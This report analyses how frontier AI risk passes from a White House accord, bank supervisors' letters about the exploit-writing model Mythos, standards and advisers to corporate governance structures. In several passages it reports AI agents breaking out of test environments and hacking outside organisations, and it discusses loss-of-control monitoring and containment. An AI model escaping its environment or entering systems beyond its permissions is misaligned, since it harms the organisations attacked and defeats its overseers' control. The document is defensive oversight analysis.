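| Layer | What companies should do | Nearest part of the Three Lines Model | Nearest part of financial reporting |
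| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they pursue the aims their makers intended) during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | First line: the engineers and managers who build and release models | A payment system that blocks an invoice until a second employee approves it |
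| Internal team | Ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that staff fix faults | Second line (risk and compliance specialists) or third line (internal audit); the wording fits either | Managers' yearly assessment of their controls, or internal audit's tests |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls, monitoring and detection work | None, since the auditor is outside the company | The external auditor's opinion on the controls |
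| Independent board committee | Oversee the teams and auditors, receive their reports and ensure that staff fix faults | The board, above all three lines | The audit committee |

The Accord addresses some of what the frameworks had handled badly. It treats loss of control as a duty to stop models from entering other people's systems, which the developers had just shown they could fail to do. The committee would also give worried employees a way to take warnings beyond the chief executive. Many frameworks had nothing on internal audit, so the promise of a checking team is a real addition, at least on paper.

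The checking team is the layer that companies could most easily interpret loosely. Internal auditors normally report to the board and leave others to fix the problems they find. The Accord refers elsewhere to "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the signatories had internal audit in mind. But the wording would also allow a company to rename an existing safety team that reports to the head of research.

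Comparing the Accord with financial reporting is useful mainly because it shows what the Accord leaves out. American companies had auditors and audit committees before the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. After those companies collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which set rules for both. An audit committee of independent directors, not the managers, must hire and oversee the external auditor. The auditor may not sell the same client certain other services, such as designing its financial systems. A public board inspects the auditors. Chief executives certify the accounts and can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. Companies also share a standard for failure, under which managers can't report that their controls are effective if they find a "material weakness", a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts.

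The Accord has no counterpart to any of this. It sets no threshold, so each company decides for itself how much biological knowledge in a model is too much. SB 53 at least gives figures for deaths and damage. The Accord requires the committee to see that staff fix faults, but it gives no one the power to stop a release. OpenAI had gone further two years earlier, when it gave a board committee the authority to delay a launch over safety concerns. The Accord also doesn't define an independent director, which matters at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace the board. The original text had no deadlines, and the Accord has no penalties. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers, so a flagrantly broken promise might still have legal consequences, but the Accord doesn't mention any.

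### "A constitution" or "a start"

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", according to Basu and Mascellino. David Sacks, who advises him on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The best argument on their side is that the companies know their own models better than any regulator, Congress has passed no comparable law, and a chief executive who has signed in person is easier to embarrass than one who has promised nothing. The Accord also leaves room for later legislation.

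Amodei, who had pressed harder than the other signatories for slower development, signed the pact but told reporters it was only "a start". Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The pact's text supports his objection, because a company could choose easy controls and honestly report that they were all working.

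Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the narrower complaint that the signatories promised independent assessments without settling who is qualified to do them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might have helped design the controls it is judging, or customers might mistake its favourable report on a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring her firm business and exclude some of its rivals. Her argument holds despite this conflict of interest, because Congress wrote similar rules for accountants after seeing what auditors did without them. But her remedies, which include accreditation, published methods and quality reviews, concern the auditor, and even an excellent auditor would have no common threshold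 to audit against.

According to Deutscher, the Accord's signatories had already adopted several of its practices, and leading developers already had controls like those in the first row of the table. The useful test for these companies is whether they add the practices they lacked.

### From promise to deadline

In October, Trump created an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the financial version of these arrangements well.

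*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) sets out the dates that Trump's AI task force agreed with the signatories at a meeting on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. By the same day it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance, according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

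The dates are an improvement, since the earlier text had none, and journalists can easily check whether each one is met. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. But the order of the dates is awkward, because the deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for having standards the auditor could use. The board committees may meet to review compliance on the day those standards are due, probably without an audit report, since the companies did not agree on a date for the auditors to finish. The standards are also "internal", which suggests that each company will write its own.

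The five deadlines cover teams, appointments and meetings. They don't yet cover signs of substantive adoption, such as a refused release or a measured fall in the number of models that get out of their test environments. A developer could meet all five on time and still run its next test exactly as it ran the last one. It could also hire an auditor who finds a serious weakness in January, and the committee would then have to decide in writing what to do about it.

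### Existential risk as a risk factor

Anthropic also warned investors in its share prospectus, which leaked in late September, that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Reuters, quoted by Basu). In the same document, it laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. Anthropic went public in November, so buyers of its shares could read both.

The prospectus's wording is at least as alarming as that of Anthropic's safety documents. The company's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* covered catastrophic risk, which it described as large-scale devastation that a model directly causes, through misuse or loss of control. The prospectus adds "existential", which in this field usually means a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future.

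The policy links a danger to a threshold that triggers a safeguard or a delay, while a prospectus links it to a possible fall in the share price. If a company leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, investors who bought its shares can sue, but if it includes the risk, it has a defence. Lawyers therefore list as many risks as they can, and listing a risk protects the company whether or not anyone acts on it. The deaths in a pandemic that began with a chatbot's advice would count in a prospectus only for what they could cost the company through lawsuits, government bans and lost customers.

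A prospectus exists to inform buyers of shares, and Anthropic makes its safety promises elsewhere. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance returns to shareholders against the public interest. They can therefore act on harm to outsiders even when it doesn't affect shareholders, although the warning to investors doesn't oblige them to.

Risk factors can still be more than a formality, because securities law penalises companies for presenting a known problem as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over allegations that it had warned of security problems that *could* arise when managers already knew of one. A developer whose models have already entered other organisations' systems would run the same legal risk if it described such access only as a possibility. Apart from what SB 53 adds,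 developers face no similar pressure to keep their safety frameworks up to date with events.

OpenAI doesn't have to publish risk factors until it sells shares to the public, though California still requires it to publish a safety framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would delay its own share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions". It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, so the delay may cost it little.

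## How regulators, standards and advisers pass frontier AI risk on

The White House Accord applies to six companies, but not to the banks and insurers that use their models. Those firms learn about frontier AI risk from their supervisors, from standards and laws, and from the accountants, law firms and directors' associations that advise their boards. Within a ten-week period in 2026, supervisors in five jurisdictions wrote to financial firms about Anthropic's Claude Mythos and models like it. Because they were all responding to the same development, a reader can compare what each included and left out.

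### Why Mythos worried bank supervisors

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software and writes exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. *NYDFS Issues Two Industry Letters Addressing Heightened Cybersecurity Risks* (Alvarez, Gaul and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, cites reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

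Banks may now be too slow to install patches for software flaws, according to the *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board of 25 June 2026* (2026), issued by the body that monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. The newest AI models can build an exploit in minutes or hours, which used to take human experts days or weeks.

Suppose a bank installs patches every 30 days, and a flaw and its patch become public at a random point in that cycle. The bank waits 15 days on average to install the patch. If attackers need ten days to build an exploit, the bank installs the patch first a third of the time, and it is open to attack for just under seven days on average. If they need an hour, the average is about 15 days, so the bank's exposure more than doubles although its practice has not changed. Weekly patching would cut the average to about three and a half days, but it would leave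 less time for testing. Banks test patches because a faulty one can bring down a payment system, and the ESRB warned that a large number of critical patches may force them to choose between staying exposed and testing less.

Attacks on many institutions at once could disrupt payments and destroy confidence in the financial system. The ESRB raised its rating of this risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). California's SB 53 also treats a large enough cyberattack by a model acting without human oversight as a catastrophe. So the supervisors started from a danger researchers had warned about, rather than a milder one.

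### What five supervisors asked for

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with bank chief executives to warn them about Mythos, according to Reuters. But Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that federal regulators had set no formal expectations by late May, and the written demands came from elsewhere.

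Canada's financial regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), acted first, emailing the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers on April 29. The email became public only in July, after Reuters obtained it through an access-to-information request. OSFI's bulletin *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), dated April, names Mythos and lists measures that institutions "can consider", such as faster patching, an up-to-date inventory of systems and timely information for boards. It also recommends including AI risks in existing enterprise risk management. OSFI told Reuters that its focus was "not the technology itself" but how institutions manage the risks of using it.

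On April 30, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, APRA (2026), wrote to the banks, insurers and pension funds it supervises. Most of the letter concerns the firms' own use of AI, and one paragraph mentions Mythos. APRA asked for timely patching and better basic security, and warned that it would pursue enforcement "where appropriate" against firms that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity. It was not proposing additional requirements "at this stage", according to a statement quoted in Capital Brief's *APRA warns banks, super funds and insurers have fallen behind*.

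In a joint statement on May 15, the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) judged that frontier models could already do more than a skilled human attacker, faster and at lower cost. They said that boards should understand the risk well enough to set strategy, that spending should reflect it, and that firms should check that they have suitable insurance. They added in a footnote that they did not intend to create new expectations.

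New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS) followed on May 21 with an advisory to chief information security officers and a longer list of measures for times of "heightened" threat, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NYDFS Issues Guidance on Frontier AI Cyber Risks, Heightened Cyber Threat Environments* (2026). Neither document changed the law, but Data Protection Report's *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026), a law firm's commentary, predicts that each new model will raise the threat further until "heightened" is normal. If so, a list written for exceptional periods would become the everyday standard without anyone adopting it as a rule.

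The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, asked for the most. In a July 7 letter to their chief executives, Buch (2026), *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, its chief supervisor placed primary responsibility on each bank's management body. She asked for an action plan by October 31, which had to name concrete measures, resources, responsible people and dates. Banks also had to address weaknesses from earlier inspections without delay. According to Pape (2026), *ECB tells banks*, the demands covered the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, so they applied to American banks before any US federal equivalent did.

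Alvarez and colleagues had meanwhile turned New York's two letters into eight steps for clients. A company should update its risk assessments, fix flaws faster, question its main suppliers, check AI-written code, improve monitoring, rehearse its response to an attack, brief its board and reconsider old systems. Six of the eight would change how the company runs its technology or deals with suppliers. The board briefing, however, is about the letters, including what DFS expects, so directors learn of the danger partly through a regulator's opinion.

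| Version | Who could be harmed | Who must act | What they must do | What would count as failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSFI, Canada, April | The institution and the wider financial system | Technology, security and risk chiefs | Consider faster patching, better detection and tested recovery | Not stated |
| APRA, Australia, April 30 | The firm's critical operations and its customers | Boards and the responsible executives | Patch promptly, understand AI, set triggers for action | Managing AI risks badly for a firm of that size and complexity |
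| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, UK, May 15 | Firms, customers, markets and financial stability | Boards, senior managers and control staff | Understand the risk, fund defences, repair flaws at scale | Not stated; existing rules apply |
| DFS, New York, May 21 | The firm's systems, private data and operations | Chief information security officers | Consider the listed measures that suit the firm | No new test; existing cybersecurity rules apply |
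| Buch, for the ECB, July 7 | Banks' systems and the services that depend on them | Management bodies | Submit a plan with measures, money, names and dates | No plan by October 31, or old weaknesses left open |
| Alvarez and colleagues, law firm, May 29 | The client, including through enforcement | The client company | Take eight steps | Falling behind what DFS expects |

The victims are banks, their customers and the financial system, since these bodies supervise banks. The last column is more of a problem, because OSFI, APRA, the UK authorities and the ECB all asked for faster repairs without giving a number of days. They had a reason, as a fixed limit could push banks to install untested patches. Instead, the ECB asked banks to include measures such as patching frequency in their risk appetite frameworks, which set out how much risk a board will accept. Developers set their own thresholds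 in much the same way, but the ECB will be able to compare one bank's answers with another's.

### What APRA found in boardrooms

Most of APRA's evidence predates Mythos. In late 2025 the regulator examined how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds used AI. All were adopting it, and many were trying it on insurance claims and loan applications. Their boards were keen on the gains in productivity and customer service, but many still lacked the technical literacy to challenge managers about the risks.

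APRA also found that boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at unpredictable model behaviour or at how a failure would affect critical operations.

Firms also had problems below board level. Most accepted that existing rules covered AI, but few had put that into practice. Many relied on written policies or later checks instead of technical blocks to stop staff using AI tools outside approved controls, so practice could differ from policy. Many internal audit and risk teams lacked the skills or tools to assess AI. In the Three Lines Model, those teams are meant to catch what managers miss, so a company could have all three lines in place and still have nobody able to test its AI models.

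APRA did not say how many firms it examined, and it reported its findings in terms of "many", "some" and "few". The findings are a supervisor's judgement and can't show how common each fault is. They are still better evidence than most surveys of directors, because a board is unlikely to report that it depends on sales presentations.

The letter asks boards to learn enough to provide "effective challenge" and to oversee an AI strategy with clear triggers for action when systems don't work as expected. These triggers resemble the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks, but they concern whether the bank can keep operating rather than what a model could do to the public.

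APRA also criticised firms for treating AI as "just another technology" and so overlooking how differently it behaves. This criticism is in tension with APRA's description of its own rules as "technology and vendor agnostic". In *APRA's AI letter*, Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) noticed the same tension. They described the regulator's letter as its first published AI-specific expectations of boards, despite the letter's neutral language.

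### What the ECB's plans have led to

By November 9 the ECB was assessing the plans it had requested and intended to send the industry feedback on good practices, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). It has not yet published results, so outsiders cannot tell whether the plans changed spending or shortened repair times.

The banks started from a poor position. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's latest annual review found cyber and IT deficiencies at 92 per cent of the banks, and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The article appeared on November 20, three weeks after the deadline, so the figures cannot measure what the plans achieved. They do explain why Buch put old, unrepaired weaknesses near the top of her letter, and they suggest that many banks needed to finish work they already knew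 about more than they needed a new framework.

The ECB also postponed its yearly questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on defences.

HSBC may be an example of a bank changing its conduct. In early December it decided to pause non-mandatory system changes so that its technology teams could concentrate on security, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks’ Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026). The decision is a real sacrifice because it delays other projects. But the report attributes it to warnings about both AI and threats to encryption, and doesn't connect it to the ECB's letter.

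Lee Clarke's work on fantasy documents is a reason to wait for evidence before praising the banks' plans. But banks have experience that the oil spill planners he studied lacked. Nobody had practised cleaning up an enormous spill, whereas banks have installed thousands of patches and can measure how long each took. A bank that promises to halve its repair time can therefore check by spring whether it did.

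### Standards and law leave most catastrophic risks with the developer

Retailers and manufacturers usually have no supervisor that will write to them about Mythos. They are more likely to encounter frontier AI risk through a standard that they choose to follow or that a customer asks them to follow.

In the United States the usual choice is the *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency. It is voluntary and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. A company using it would assign responsibility for its AI, list where it uses AI and who could be affected, test for problems, and decide which ones to fix first. Where "catastrophic risks are present", NIST advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying the system until they can manage the risks. This resembles the pause that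 developers' frameworks describe, but NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is too much.

NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024), a companion for systems that produce text, images or code, lists twelve risks and more than 200 suggested actions. Two of the risks clearly concern catastrophic misuse. One is easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is information security, which includes the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws that Mythos later made familiar. Loss of control is not on the list. NIST limited the profile to risks with existing evidence and excluded speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That choice was defensible in 2024 but looks out of date after the test escapes of 2026. OSFI's *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, published in July 2026, still refers banks to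 the 2024 edition.

An insurer using NIST's profile would probably mark the weapons risk as not applicable and leave it out of its own version, because it cannot test a rented model for knowledge of nerve agents as the developer can. NIST allows this, since it does not expect every organisation to take every action.

Outside bodies can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The company must have an AI policy, assess risks, run internal audits and have senior managers review the results. It must also assess the consequences of its AI systems for individuals and society, not only for itself. But the certificate covers the management system, not the safety of any model, and the company decides what the certifier examines. A retailer could have its management of a customer service assistant certified without anyone checking what else the underlying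 model can do.

The EU AI Act writes the division between developers and users into law. Its strictest duties for general-purpose models fall on the providers of the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's figure. These providers must test their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. They can show compliance by following a code of practice, which names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

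Companies that use AI, which the Act calls deployers, have narrower duties, mostly for uses the Act classes as high-risk, such as deciding who gets a loan. A bank that uses AI this way will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep logs and report serious problems. These rules mainly protect the loan applicant. The bank would take on a provider's duties for the model itself only if it modified the model heavily. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used in the original training, which few ordinary companies will come near.

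### What advisers add and remove

Accountants and law firms then explain these documents to companies that may never read them, and their explanations can differ. In its letter, APRA wrote that it would pursue enforcement "where appropriate". Nixon and colleagues, at the Australian law firm Clayton Utz, kept that condition, which preserves the regulator's discretion. But MinterEllison's *APRA sharpens expectations on AI governance and risk management* (2026), from another Australian firm, warned that failing to respond "will inevitably lead to regulatory intervention or enforcement".

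Something similar happened in Canada, where the software firm Fundmore.ai told lenders to read OSFI's July bulletin on companies' own use of AI as a list of the questions OSFI would start asking. Its article, *OSFI's Agentic AI Bulletin Is a Checklist Disguised as Guidance* (2026), accepts that the bulletin created no new legal duty. A lender that follows the article's advice will do more than the law requires, so the article in effect makes the bulletin stricter. But the lender may also consider only the listed questions, although OSFI had asked institutions to judge their own risks.

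The accountants' notes tend to change the reason for acting from the danger itself to the regulator's demand. Deloitte's *AI-enabled cyber threats are no longer a future concern* (2026) calls the threats "a current supervisory priority". KPMG's *EZB calls for an action plan to combat AI driven cyberattacks* (2026) describes response teams collapsing under repeated waves of attacks, then moves to the ECB's deadline. Both firms report the demand accurately, and a deadline may well get a busy executive to act sooner than the danger would. But a company that acted to satisfy the ECB has less reason to continue once the ECB is satisfied.

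Directors' associations move more slowly and give general advice. The US National Association of Corporate Directors has for years published a handbook that tells boards to treat cyber risk as a risk to the whole enterprise, not only an IT matter. Its 2023 edition added a principle on cooperating with others to make whole systems more resilient, which fits the ESRB's concern about attacks that spread between banks. In Australia, the Australian Institute of Company Directors published *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2024) with the University of Technology Sydney's Human Technology Institute. It covers roles, skills, policies and monitoring for a company's own use of AI. A director who followed it would probably have avoided some of the faults APRA found, but would have learned little about Mythos.

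The White House Accord reached boards the same way in November. Five weeks after the signing, EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026). It presented the Accord as an occasion for boards to strengthen AI governance "through more active oversight". The Accord binds no board outside its six signatories, so EY took it to a wider audience. EY's advice also shifts the focus from what models can do to how boards supervise. An ordinary company could apply all four of the Accord's layers to its customer service assistant, but it would have no equivalent of the tests for biological or chemical threats.

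*APRA's AI governance wake-up call for financial services leaders* (EY, 2026) treats APRA's letter in the same spirit. "Wake-up call" is a fair description, since APRA had found faults, but EY also sells the help that boards might want in response. One of the four writers of its note on the Accord is a partner in its risk consulting business, and the Accord creates work for outside auditors. This gives EY a reason to describe the Accord as relevant to many boards. It doesn't make the advice wrong, since APRA found that ordinary companies do need people who can check their AI.

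### Is the narrowing to cybersecurity a dilution?

The ESRB's warning defines frontier AI models as general-purpose models capable of materially affecting "offensive or defensive cyber operations". A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Buch also narrows the idea in her letter, writing that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but make known ones faster and larger. A director who knew frontier AI only from these documents would see it as a reason to patch software sooner.

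The narrowing is sensible if each organisation should handle the part of the danger that it can affect. A bank can patch its systems, separate its networks and rehearse a recovery, but it cannot align a model because it has no access to the training process. If a supervisor required every bank's board to assess whether AI might help someone cause a pandemic, the directors would ask the developer, who would send a presentation. APRA has already described how boards use vendors' presentations. The board would probably record the developer's reassurances in its minutes, and the exercise would take time from people who could have been repairing systems.

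Good defences also protect a bank against AI models that have escaped their developers. Muncaster (2026), in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*, reported on a letter to G20 governments from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to markets. He noted that such warnings came after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked outside organisations. To the organisation attacked, loss of control looks like a break-in, so the same fix, made in time, keeps out both a thief using Mythos and an escaped model. The bank doesn't have to know which is attacking.

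In its July bulletin, OSFI also addresses loss of control in a more limited form. It asks institutions to give each AI agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, require human approval for high-impact actions, and log what the agent does. These are ordinary security measures, but they are also a modest version of what a developer would do to contain a model it did not fully trust.

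The argument that the change is a dilution rests on what banks could do besides defend themselves. Banks lend to AI companies, and insurers and pension funds can buy shares in them. A lender could make safety tests a condition of a loan, much as it already asks borrowers for audited accounts. The ECB's November overview treats banks' lending to AI-related firms, about €62 billion or 1.2 per cent of their corporate exposures, only as money the banks might lose. The UK authorities mentioned insurance as something for firms to buy. Neither OSFI nor APRA, which supervise insurers, asked in their letters whether insurers could use their prices or conditions to make AI companies more careful.

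This omission matters more for some institutions than for others. The €62 billion includes chipmakers, data centres and ordinary software companies, and the ECB describes large euro-area banks' direct role in funding the AI supply chain as relatively minor. Most of these banks would have little influence over Anthropic or OpenAI even if they tried to use it. But for an institution that finances a developer on a large scale, the supervisors' version leaves out conduct that the original warning might have required.

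Almost every bank can use its position as a customer to question AI developers about risk. APRA asked firms to obtain contracts that let them examine AI services and learn about material changes, and to have a workable way of leaving a critical supplier. It had found that some firms depended heavily on one provider, few had tested an exit, and there was little evidence of contract terms on audit rights or incident notification. A bank with these terms and a workable exit could ask a developer whether its models had left their test environments, and move its business if the answer was bad. Otherwise, it has to take the developer's word. On this point, companies received the warning in full, but many had not acted on it.

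Restricting access to a model can make it harder for banks to defend themselves. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, it kept the model from criminals but also from most of the companies they might attack. A researcher worried about catastrophe would probably count the restriction as a safeguard. The ESRB saw uneven access as a hazard, because institutions without the best models would defend themselves less well, and one weak bank could endanger others. It asked for measures to give EU institutions timely access. According to the law firm Linklaters (2026), the European Commission promised guidance by the end of the year on how developers could grant it.

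The division of labour also fails if developers don't do their part. The ESRB called defence by single institutions "insufficient" and wanted AI providers, software makers and governments to take part, but it has no authority over AI providers. Financial supervisors have one indirect way to reach them through the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU law behind the ECB's letter, which lets the EU's financial authorities oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Linklaters (2026) reported in a later note that the authorities have begun asking those suppliers how they find and reduce AI-related risks. The authorities' first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Google and Microsoft, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI.

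## What ordinary companies have set up

Ordinary companies usually respond to the letters, standards and client notes with some combination of a board committee with AI in its charter, a steering committee of managers, a policy on employees' use of AI, an inventory of AI systems, and a form that staff complete before using AI for a new purpose. Many large companies already had versions of these for cybersecurity or data protection, so the easiest response is to add AI to them.

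### The five structures

A board can make a committee responsible for AI by adding one sentence to its charter, the document that sets out what the committee is for. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, by Wenger of Glass Lewis, gives examples from 2025 proxy statements, the documents companies send shareholders before the annual meeting. Glass Lewis advises investors on how to vote. Citigroup's Technology Committee reviews AI among the trends that may affect the bank's strategy and receives information from managers about their generative AI policies. At Lockheed Martin, the defence manufacturer, the full board keeps the main responsibility and three committees take parts of it. The audit committee, for example, discusses the use of AI in finance and accounting.

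The passages that Wenger quotes don't specify any event that would require a committee to meet, or any use of AI that the committee itself must approve. Meta, which trains frontier models, uses much the same language. Its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee oversees "artificial intelligence development and implementation, and related risk exposures", a phrase general enough to cover a retailer's chatbot.

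Below the board, the most common structure is a central AI council or steering committee. Morrison (2026), in *AI Governance*, summarises a survey of 130 executives by the Conference Board, a business think tank. Of those executives, 52 per cent said their company had such a body, 36 per cent said it left coordination to separate departments or business units, and 12 per cent said it had no formal coordination.

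The people who run AI governance don't always fit the Three Lines Model. Morgan Stanley's *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026) includes a survey of 200 executives who work on AI governance at companies with revenue above $100 million. They most often worked in strategy (26 per cent), marketing and communications (20 per cent) and business development and sales (17 per cent). The bank drew the respondents from a survey about sustainability, which may have skewed the mix. Even so, many of them probably have a stake in the AI uses they are supposed to judge.

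Most of the executives in that survey said employees could use only approved AI tools for work (71 per cent) and had to refer AI output to a separate human reviewer in riskier situations (69 per cent). EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) cites a survey of US employees in which 58 per cent admitted giving sensitive company information to a language model. Written rules alone don't prevent this, and APRA criticised Australian firms for relying on them without technical blocks.

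The inventory is possibly the most useful of the five structures. If a developer announced a serious flaw in a model, a company with a good inventory could find every service that depends on that model within an hour. Only 41 per cent of Morgan Stanley's respondents said they had a complete inventory, with a named owner for each model. The same share had formal testing fully in place.

### One proposal, from form to review

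The approval form connects the other four structures to decisions. Suppose the insurer's head of claims wants the customer service assistant to settle travel claims of up to $500 on its own, which would require it to read doctors' letters. Companies arrange the process differently, but a reasonably complete version, with invented details, would run as follows.

1. **Intake.** The head of claims writes down what the assistant will do, which model it uses, what data it will read and who could suffer from a mistake. A compliance officer compares this with the company's policy. *Refusal is possible here* if the model is not on the approved list, or if the policy forbids AI to make final decisions on claims.
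2. **Scoring.** The risk team rates the proposal. A low score usually sends it straight through, and a high score sends it to the steering committee. Nobody refuses anything at this stage, but the score decides whether anyone with the power to refuse will see the proposal.
3. **Specialist review.** A privacy lawyer considers the medical letters, a security engineer considers what the assistant could do with access to payments, and testers run 1,000 old claims through it and compare the results with what employees decided. *Refusal is possible here* on any of the three grounds, if the specialists have a veto and not only a right to comment.
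4. **Committee decision.** The steering committee approves the proposal, refuses it or attaches conditions. It might lower the limit to $200 and require an employee to confirm every rejected claim. *Refusal is possible here*, and this is the one that would appear in the minutes.
5. **Review.** The system goes into the inventory with the head of claims as its owner. After three months she reports how often it was wrong. *The committee can withdraw its approval here*, and it should see the proposal again if she wants a higher limit or new data.

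A proposal becomes harder to refuse at each stage. At intake the head of claims has spent only an afternoon on a form, but by the time the committee meets she may have paid for testing and promised savings to the chief executive. A committee that sees only finished proposals therefore tends to approve them with conditions. Teams can also avoid the process by never filling in the form or by describing the tool as a minor upgrade.

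The process has a less obvious gap after approval. The developer may replace the model with a far more capable one while the insurer keeps using the assistant for the same task. If only a new use requires a new form, nobody at the insurer will decide whether to accept the new model. A better rule would send the proposal back to stage three whenever the model changes.

That gap matters for catastrophic risk because companies approve particular uses of a model, while researchers worry about dangers from the model itself. The insurer's reviewers could assess the model's use for travel claims thoroughly without considering how it might help someone make a pathogen. Two questions would keep part of the original warning in the review with little extra work. The security engineer could consider what the assistant could reach if it stopped following instructions, and the purchasing team could ask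 the developer about escapes from test environments.

Companies seem readier to apply AI principles internally than to set standards for suppliers. According to Morrison, respondents to the Conference Board survey put their principles into practice mainly through internal governance (53 per cent), staff training (53 per cent) and system design (44 per cent), and less through supplier standards. APRA found a similar gap in Australian firms' contracts with AI suppliers, and here the narrowing does look like dilution.

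### How many companies have them

Published estimates of the share of companies whose boards oversee AI range from 8 per cent to more than half. The lowest comes from the proxy adviser Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), whose *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) found that 245 of 3,048 US companies disclosed board oversight of AI. EY examined 80 of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, and found that 40 per cent had assigned AI oversight to at least one board committee.

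| Source | Companies | Evidence | Board oversight or committee | AI policy or principles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ISS | 3,048 in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 | Public disclosures, January 2026 | 8% disclose board oversight | 9% disclose a policy |
| Wenger, for Glass Lewis | S&P 100 | 2025 proxy statements | 54% disclose board oversight | 45% disclose a policy |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | Filings to July 31, 2025 | 48% mention AI in the board's risk oversight; 40% name a committee | 25% disclose a framework, principles or guidelines |
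| Morrison, on the Conference Board survey | 130 executives, largely from US public companies | Answers to a questionnaire | 52% have a management council or steering committee | 63% have a framework or principles |

Company size explains much of the gap. The S&P 100 contains only very large companies, while the Russell 3000 covers nearly the whole US stock market, including companies with a few hundred employees and little or no legal department.

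The four counts also measure different things. ISS, Glass Lewis and EY counted only what companies published, and a company may have an internal AI policy that no outsider has seen. ISS suggests that most companies are adopting AI in a "policy vacuum", but its data can't show that. The survey includes unpublished structures but probably overcounts, because executives who agree to answer questions about AI governance are likely to work at companies that have some. The true share of large companies with a steering committee may well be near half. These sources give almost no basis for estimating the share among small companies.

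Glass Lewis found that 54 per cent of S&P 100 companies disclosed board oversight of AI and 45 per cent disclosed an AI policy, but only 28 per cent disclosed both. Companies that disclosed board oversight were therefore only slightly more likely than average to have disclosed a policy (52 per cent, compared with 45 per cent).

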